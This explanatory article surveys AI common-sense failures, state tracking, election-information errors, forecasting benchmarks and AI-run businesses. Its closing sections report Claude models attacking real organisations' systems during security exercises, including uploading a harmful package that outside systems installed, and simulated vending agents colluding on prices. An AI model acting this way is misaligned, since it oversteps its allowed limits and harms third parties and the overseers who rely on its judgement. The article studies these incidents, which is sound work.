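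In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model the question ten times. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, always answered "drive", and 33 never did. Of 10,000 people who answered the same question, 71.5% said drive. Perplexity's Sonar Pro sometimes gave the right answer for an absurd reason: walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a 50-meter drive.

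A right answer can therefore be misleading. A model might answer "drive" because it has worked out that the car must be at the car wash, or because it tends to choose the cautious option. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates these explanations by changing one fact. Someone going to the car wash to buy a gift card can walk, so a model that still answers "drive" has not understood the situation.

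They wrote 100 pairs of everyday scenarios following this plan and had people check them. A hidden requirement makes the less convenient option necessary in only one scenario of each pair. The table shows how often some of the ten models chose the less convenient option.

| | When necessary | When unnecessary | Difference (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 points |
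| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 83 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 points |
| People | 96% | 10% | 87 points |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, but it also applied requirements that did not exist. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as people, though the human score is slightly inflated because the researchers kept only scenarios on which most raters agreed.

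The models did worst when an object had to be at the destination, as the car does at the car wash. On average, they chose the necessary option 73% of the time in these cases, compared with at least 92% for every other kind of requirement. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tires put on a car, they chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

Li and colleagues also looked at how the distance affected seven models whose weights are public. For each distance d they measured

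w(d) = log P(walk) − log P(drive),

which is above zero when the model prefers walking. A model that understood the problem would stay below zero at every distance. Instead, w fell as the distance grew, in almost the same curve as for a trip to a coffee shop, only lower. Six of the models preferred walking to a car wash 100 meters away and switched to driving somewhere between 200 meters and 3 kilometers. They treated the need for the car as one consideration to weigh against the short walk, when it should have settled the question.

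Newer models often fail on harder versions. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,145 requests that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and added numbers that could prompt a model to calculate. Claude Opus 4.7 avoided the trap in 54.8% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 45.5%. These scores are a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers selected requests that a strong model had already failed. Neither study tested GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

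When Wu and colleagues removed the misleading task and asked only about the underlying fact, models could often supply the knowledge they had failed to use. In 44% of all cases, GLM-5.1 pointed out the problem and then went along with the request anyway. The surrounding instructions can also matter a great deal. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car-wash question correctly 100 times out of 100 when the prompt contained only a short framework for reasoning. When the researchers put the same framework inside longer prompts of the kind companies use, the model was right 0% to 30% of the time.

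Better prompts did not reliably solve the problem. Li and colleagues tried three kinds of prompt on four models, and only one of the twelve combinations clearly improved a model's ability to tell the paired scenarios apart. Some prompts just made models more cautious.

These results count against the claim that common sense is missing from text, since the models had evidently learned that a car must be present to be washed. They give some support to Dreyfus and Fodor, who thought the hard part was using the right fact at the right moment.

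### Swapping objects between boxes

Other situations can be understood without unstated facts, but they change several times. State tracking means keeping an up-to-date record of a situation as it changes. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) notes that following a story, a chess game or a running program depends on state tracking.

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, use an example with three boxes and one swap. A second swap makes it a little harder:

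| | Box R | Box S | Box T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | rabbit | sock | toy |
| Swap the contents of R and S | sock | rabbit | toy |
| Swap the contents of S and T | sock | toy | rabbit |

The order of the swaps matters. If someone swaps S and T first and then R and S, Box R ends up with the toy instead of the sock. A system therefore has to work out the combined effect of the swaps in the right order, and cannot get the answer by counting how often the text mentions each box.

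### The limit on answering at once

A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers. If it has 60 layers and must answer immediately, it has the same 60 layers whether the question lists five swaps or 5,000. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the consequences of this limit. Under realistic assumptions about numerical precision, such a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of simple logic gates can solve if the circuits may grow wider, but not deeper, as inputs get longer.

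Tracking swaps among five boxes appears to be outside this class. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) uses an equivalent task, combining a long series of rearrangements of five objects. Tracking three or four boxes has a mathematical shortcut that fits in a fixed depth, so the limit does not apply to the example of the rabbit and the sock.

The result depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than another class, NC¹, which most experts believe but nobody has proved. Such confidence can be misplaced, as the 3SUM and shortest-path results of October 2026 showed. The limit also concerns lists of unlimited length. A network can combine swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which reduces 512 swaps to one rearrangement in nine rounds. A network with enough layers could therefore handle any list a person is likely to write,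 though it might not learn this method in training.

Writing out steps removes the limit. After each swap, the model writes down what is in every box, and that text becomes part of its input. The next step needs only the latest line and the next swap, so each step stays small however many swaps there are. A 60-layer model that writes 500 steps runs its layers 500 times in sequence, for a total depth of 30,000. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that if the number of written steps can grow as a fixed power of the input's length, an idealized transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. If the number of steps grows only logarithmically, the transformer is still limited to TC⁰.

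So the claim that the architecture cannot track a changing situation is probably true of a transformer that must answer immediately, at least for long enough lists, but false of one that can write before answering, as reasoning models do. However, the theorem shows only that suitable weights exist. A trained model may still make mistakes that add up over many steps, as in the Tower of Hanoi, so for long lists it would do better to write a short program.

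### A board inside the network

A network capable of tracking a situation may not have learned to do so. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues looked for evidence of such learning in a small transformer they had trained on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move flips some of the opponent's discs. The researchers gave the network only lists of moves, such as "E3", from about 20 million randomly generated games, with no description of the board.

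The network learned to name a legal next move more than 99.9% of the time. The researchers then trained a second, much smaller network to read the contents of each square from the first one's internal activity. The second network was wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with 26% when they did the same with an untrained network. When they edited the first network's activity so that it represented a disc of the other color, its predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board, which shows that it was using its representation of the board to predict moves.

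Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that the representation was simpler than it had seemed. The network recorded whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white. In 2025, Yifei Yuan and Anders Søgaard trained seven language models on Othello and found board representations in all of them, with up to 99% accuracy.

This is strong evidence that learning to predict sequences can produce a model of the situation they describe. But Othello has only 64 squares and exact rules, and a complete list of moves determines the state of the board. Modeling the physical world, which is LeCun's aim according to Brown University (2026), is much harder.

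### A map with impossible streets

In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues found the opposite when they trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The networks nearly always proposed a legal next turn and usually found a valid route to the destination. But when the researchers reconstructed a street map from these routes, it included streets that do not exist, some of them at impossible angles or passing over other streets.

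The faults showed up when a route changed. With detours at only 1% of turns, one network's success rate fell from nearly 100% to 67%. Vafa's later study of planetary orbits similarly found that a model could predict accurately without having learned the underlying law.

Differences in training data help explain why the Othello and taxi results differ. Vafa and colleagues found that a network trained on random routes through Manhattan recovered a much better map than networks trained on efficient routes. When they applied the same tests to Othello, a network trained on random games did well and one trained on championship games did badly. Experts avoid foolish moves and taxi drivers avoid pointless detours, so their records contain little about what happens after either. Ordinary text may have the same weakness, since few people write about mistakes such as walking to a car wash and leaving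 the car at home.

### Whether language models keep a running record

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for something like the Othello board in general language models. They gave models stories about seven boxes, with someone adding, removing and moving objects. They then tried to read each object's location from the internal activity of CodeLlama-13B, a model with 13 billion weights.

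For the box in the question, they could tell which of the mentioned objects it contained almost 90% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. For the boxes in general, they could locate an object less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% by guessing. The model apparently gathered the information it needed once the question specified a box, rather than keeping a full record of the boxes as it read.

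Oh and Demberg found much the same in four models from Google and Meta. After the rabbit and the sock were swapped, the models kept the original pairs instead of storing the new arrangement. When asked about Box R, they looked up what had been in Box S. In one of the models, 38 of the 672 attention heads (the parts that pass information between tokens) were enough to get 89% of the answers right.

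Gathering information at the end is a sensible method for a short story, and people sometimes do it too. But CodeLlama-13B used a risky shortcut for removals. When someone took the jar out of a box, the model marked the word "jar" as one to avoid, without tying the mark to that box. It could therefore leave out a jar when asked about a different box that contained one. Tang and colleagues predicted errors from this mechanism and then found them in the model's answers. Turning off the mark fixed some of them.

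All of these models were small or medium-sized and had to answer immediately, which is when the theory predicts trouble. A reasoning model can write down the contents of the boxes after every change, which gives it a running record in its text even if it keeps none internally.

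## Keeping up with events over time

The last item on Larson's list is events in the world. These facts keep changing after developers finish the model, whereas a story about boxes contains every fact needed to answer a question about them. To keep up with events, a system has to find out what has changed, decide which reports to trust and remember what it learned last week.

### Why a model's knowledge stops

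Developers collect training text up to some date, the knowledge cutoff, so the model's weights contain nothing about later events. The training data also includes less about events shortly before the cutoff, because people keep writing about an event for years after it happens. If a politician retires a month before the cutoff, the data may include a few weeks of articles about the retirement and decades of articles about the politician running for office.

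Developers compensate for this in several ways:

- **Search.** Software finds web pages or database entries and adds their text to the model's input, which engineers call retrieval. It helps only if a good page exists and the search finds it.
- **Long inputs.** A user can give the model the documents directly, such as every email about a project. But the input has a maximum length, and a model may overlook a detail buried in a long one.
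- **Stored notes.** The model writes notes to a file and reads them in later sessions. This works if it wrote down the right thing and looks it up at the right time.

None of these changes the weights, so critics who want models to learn on the job regard them as poor substitutes.

### One question about an election

In October 2026, journalists at *The Washington Post* asked six chatbots to make voter guides for addresses in every US county. Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, describe what went wrong in more than 3,000 guides. Suppose a voter asks who is running for the House of Representatives at a particular address. The chatbot can fail at any of these steps:

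1. **Search.** The chatbot has to look the answer up and work out which congressional district the address is in. The guides failed to name a district 48% of the time, and 22% of those that named one got it wrong.
2. **Choice of source.** For an address in Burke County, Georgia, ChatGPT cited a small website, much of it AI-generated, that put the county in the wrong district. The owner, who described himself as "just a guy with a laptop", has since corrected it.
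3. **Conflict with older knowledge.** Google's AI Mode put a Maryland address in the wrong district, then said that the district's congressman, Steny Hoyer, was facing a Republican challenger. Hoyer had announced his retirement in January.
4. **Summary.** Claude told a Wyoming voter that it could confirm a US Senate race between Curt Meier and Ana Cordova. Both were real candidates, but Meier was running for state treasurer and Cordova for superintendent of public instruction.

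A wrong answer often doesn't show which step failed. Hoyer's name, for example, might have come from the model's weights or from an old web page. Even if each of the four steps goes right 95% of the time, only about 81% of the answers will be right, assuming errors are independent.

Better reasoning can't fully make up for missing information. Democracy Works' *AI and Our Elections Trust Problem* warns that where election offices don't publish good information online, chatbots answer anyway, using whatever else they find. Democracy Works supplies voting information to AI companies, so it has an interest in making this claim, but the Georgia case supports it.

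Avoiding some of the mistakes didn't require recent news. Amazon's Alexa listed Chuck Schumer's New York Senate seat as up for election in 2026. Schumer won it in 2022 and Senate terms last six years, so a model trained on nothing published since 2023 could have worked out that the next election is in 2028.

### Accuracy on news and voting

In one of the largest studies of how AI assistants answer news questions, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about current affairs in 14 languages. The European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, ran the study with the BBC and published it as *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025).

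The EBU and BBC found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, though not all of these were factual errors. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and included attributing a claim to a broadcaster that had not made it. About 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, according to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*. Gemini raised the average, with significant issues in 76% of its answers. If all four assistants answered the same number of questions, the other three averaged about 35%.

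The broadcasters were judging products that compete with them for an audience, but they also know best what their own reports said. The assistants were already improving. In a BBC study from February 2025, 51% of answers to questions about BBC news had significant issues. The comparable figure in the BBC's part of the later study was 37%, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals.

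The EBU and BBC do not appear to have repeated the study in 2026. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, ran a smaller test that year, asking leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* analyzes the answers to 22 questions. Many of the answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods that circulate about sensitive topics such as asylum support. But chatbots sometimes presented old figures or policies as current, and several described rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied to all of it.

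Voting rules are a harder case because they vary by state and county and change with every election. Innovating for the Public Good, a US nonprofit, commissioned a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools before the November 2026 midterms. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of the answers about how to vote given in October contained an outdated or inaccurate fact, and 5.9% contained an error that could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

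Error rates varied more by chatbot than by question. Claude gave wrong or outdated information in one in three voting answers, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) describes an earlier study that found problems in nearly a third of voting answers, but that study counted incomplete answers as well as outdated ones.

Companies can fix many of these errors without improving the model. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* describes plans to give ChatGPT live vote counts from the Associated Press and voting information from Democracy Works. ChatGPT would then use sources that people have already chosen instead of running an open-ended search. Chatbots still have to judge sources themselves on topics without such an arrangement.

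AI chatbots can keep up with events well. In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. For instance, they asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv, when Russia had shelled it in June. Every chatbot caught that falsehood, and overall the chatbots challenged false claims more often than the search engines did (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The alternatives to chatbots also make mistakes, so it makes sense to compare them when deciding whether to trust a chatbot with the news.

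### Forecasting what happens next

Forecasting is a stricter test of whether a system can follow events, because no web page contains the answer yet. The system has to find the latest facts, weigh them and say how likely something is. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the average of

(p − o)²,

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, and lower is better.

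The best-known test is *ForecastBench* (2024), a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions about future events. In 2024, superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, clearly beat the best language model on a random sample of 200 questions. In a later round, GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081 (lower is better), according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test. The institute then found that the gap had narrowed to 0.017, and in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* it projected that AI would catch up around November 2026.

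The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July, several AI systems had scores statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked first, with entries from xAI and Google DeepMind close behind. ForecastBench has two kinds of question. Dataset questions ask where a published series, such as a share price, will stand on a certain date, and AI systems had matched superforecasters on these by May. Market questions come from prediction platforms, where people bet on or estimate the chances of events, many of them one-offs. In July, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions too.

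There are good reasons to doubt that this is parity. The superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the institute has to compare forecasts of different events by adjusting for how hard the questions were. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a "frozen human baseline". Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute also accepts that the comparison becomes less reliable over time and planned a new human round for the fall of 2026.

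Another weakness of the market questions is that forecasters receive the current market price along with the question. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 forecasters did worse than the price they were given, and that none reliably beat it. A system that copied the price would therefore do about as well as the superforecasters. This makes the human score less impressive too, and it makes a high rank on these questions weak evidence of independent judgment. Dataset questions avoid this problem, but they favor systems that can look up a lot of data and calculate how often something has happened before.

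Despite these doubts, AI has closed most of a gap that was obvious in 2024. Cassi's method may explain part of the difference between these results and the voter guides. Its system splits a question into smaller ones, searches for each, and filters what it finds by relevance and date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and sets a final number. A free chatbot that answers in seconds does much less checking. So some of the errors about elections probably reflect how much work companies pay for per answer, as well as what the models can do.

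### Running a shop

Running a business, unlike answering separate forecasting questions, requires an AI agent to deal with the consequences of its earlier decisions. Andon Labs, an AI safety start-up, built a simulation called Vending-Bench to test whether an agent can keep a small business going for a year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which the agent manages a vending machine's stock, orders, prices and daily fees. It also has to deal with late deliveries, refund demands and suppliers who try to cheat it.

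A model cannot fit the whole year into its input. It writes 60 to 100 million tokens during a run, but its input holds only 69,000, about a thousandth of that, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*. Software removes the older messages, and the model depends on its own notes and reminders for anything no longer in its input.

Early models soon lost track of events. In tests from late 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet concluded that someone had hacked its bank account and tried to contact the FBI, according to Andon Labs' own history as recounted in *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026). In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model to beat the human baseline on the original simulation. The second version leaves much more room for improvement. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000 in the simulated year, and Epoch AI notes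 that even the top models earn only a small fraction of that.

In August 2026, Andon Labs reported results from a competitive version, in which Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. This figure isn't directly comparable with the $63,000, because the machines were competing for the same customers. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), the models also coordinated their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

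Andon Labs has tried the same thing with real products. In 2025 an agent ran a vending machine in Anthropic's office, where it gave goods away, turned down good deals and claimed to have a body. A second phase went better, but IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out that nobody knows which change helped, because the team had changed the model, instructions, tools and division of labor all at once. By the end of the year, according to technews, the leading models could run a vending machine at a profit, but they were still easy to exploit. *Wall Street Journal* reporters talked one vending agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

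In April 2026, Andon Labs gave agents two larger businesses, a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Both were losing money in September, partly because of rent and wages. The shop's agent, Luna, runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. It also wrote an attendance policy, then lost track of it while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that for months Luna only issued warnings and arranged training. Andon Labs eventually told it to search its memory for its own rules and reconsider. Luna then recommended dismissing the employee, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out.

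The café's agent, Mona, ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove. When the staff pointed this out, it suggested using a high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches because fresh tomatoes kept spoiling (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). These mistakes resemble walking to the car wash, since canned tomatoes don't spoil but are no use in a fresh sandwich.

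### Models that were told they were in a simulation

In some of the most serious failures of 2026, the important fact was about the model's own situation. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during security exercises. The instructions said the exercise was a simulation with no internet access. A configuration mistake had left the models connected, and they saw a good deal of evidence that their surroundings were real.

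They handled this evidence differently:

- **Claude Mythos 5** kept stating that it was in a simulation. It uploaded a harmful package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.
- **An internal research model** spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a complete replica. It later realized its mistake and stopped. When Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points, the model usually carried on.
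- **Claude Opus 4.7** recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it, because the company had the same name as the fictional target.

The fourth case, which Anthropic has studied less, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gave a first account of three of the cases. At the time, the company thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same outputs without the rest of the episode, the copies were much more likely to recognize a real system.

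That comparison is not entirely fair to the model in the incident, because the copies had not read the instructions. A model with good reason to trust its instructions should give them some weight. Suppose it starts out 99% sure that it is in a simulation, then finds something 20 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. By Bayes' rule, it should still be about 83% sure. But a second, independent finding of the same strength should reduce that to about 20%. The runs lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours, so the instructions can explain an early mistake much better than a persistent one.

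In a more damaging experiment, Anthropic edited the evidence to make it clearer that the surroundings were real. Mythos 5 acknowledged more readily that it might do real harm, but it mostly acted as before and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. A wrong belief therefore cannot fully explain its behavior. Anthropic calls the behavior recklessness, and found no sign that the models tried to hide what they had done or pursued any goal beyond the exercise.

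### Missing memory, missing inference or the wrong training

We can separate these explanations by supplying what seems to be missing and seeing whether the behavior changes. Luna recovered once someone told it to look up its policy. The agent had the rule in its notes all along and could apply it, but it didn't treat the repeated lateness as a reason to check. Larger memories won't fix this unless models also learn when to consult them.

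Mona is a better example of missing inference, because after learning that there was no stove, it came up with another unworkable idea. Alexa's mistake about Schumer's seat also looks like a failure to draw an easy conclusion, though Alexa might have copied the error from a bad page.

Mythos 5 had the evidence, and copies of the same model could interpret it. The models in AbductionBench also stuck to their first hypothesis, but most had their reasoning switched off, whereas Mythos 5 reasoned at length and used the reasoning to justify continuing. Training is a plausible explanation. If a model is rewarded for completing an exercise, it gains no reward by stopping to check whether the exercise is real, so training may favor interpretations that let it continue.

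However, Anthropic looked for such a cause and did not find a single one. Biased reasoning appeared in some reinforcement learning runs but did not become more common as training went on, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation. Adding more training exercises aimed at good conduct did reduce the biased reasoning. In a simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true this time. Anthropic has commissioned METR to investigate the incidents independently.
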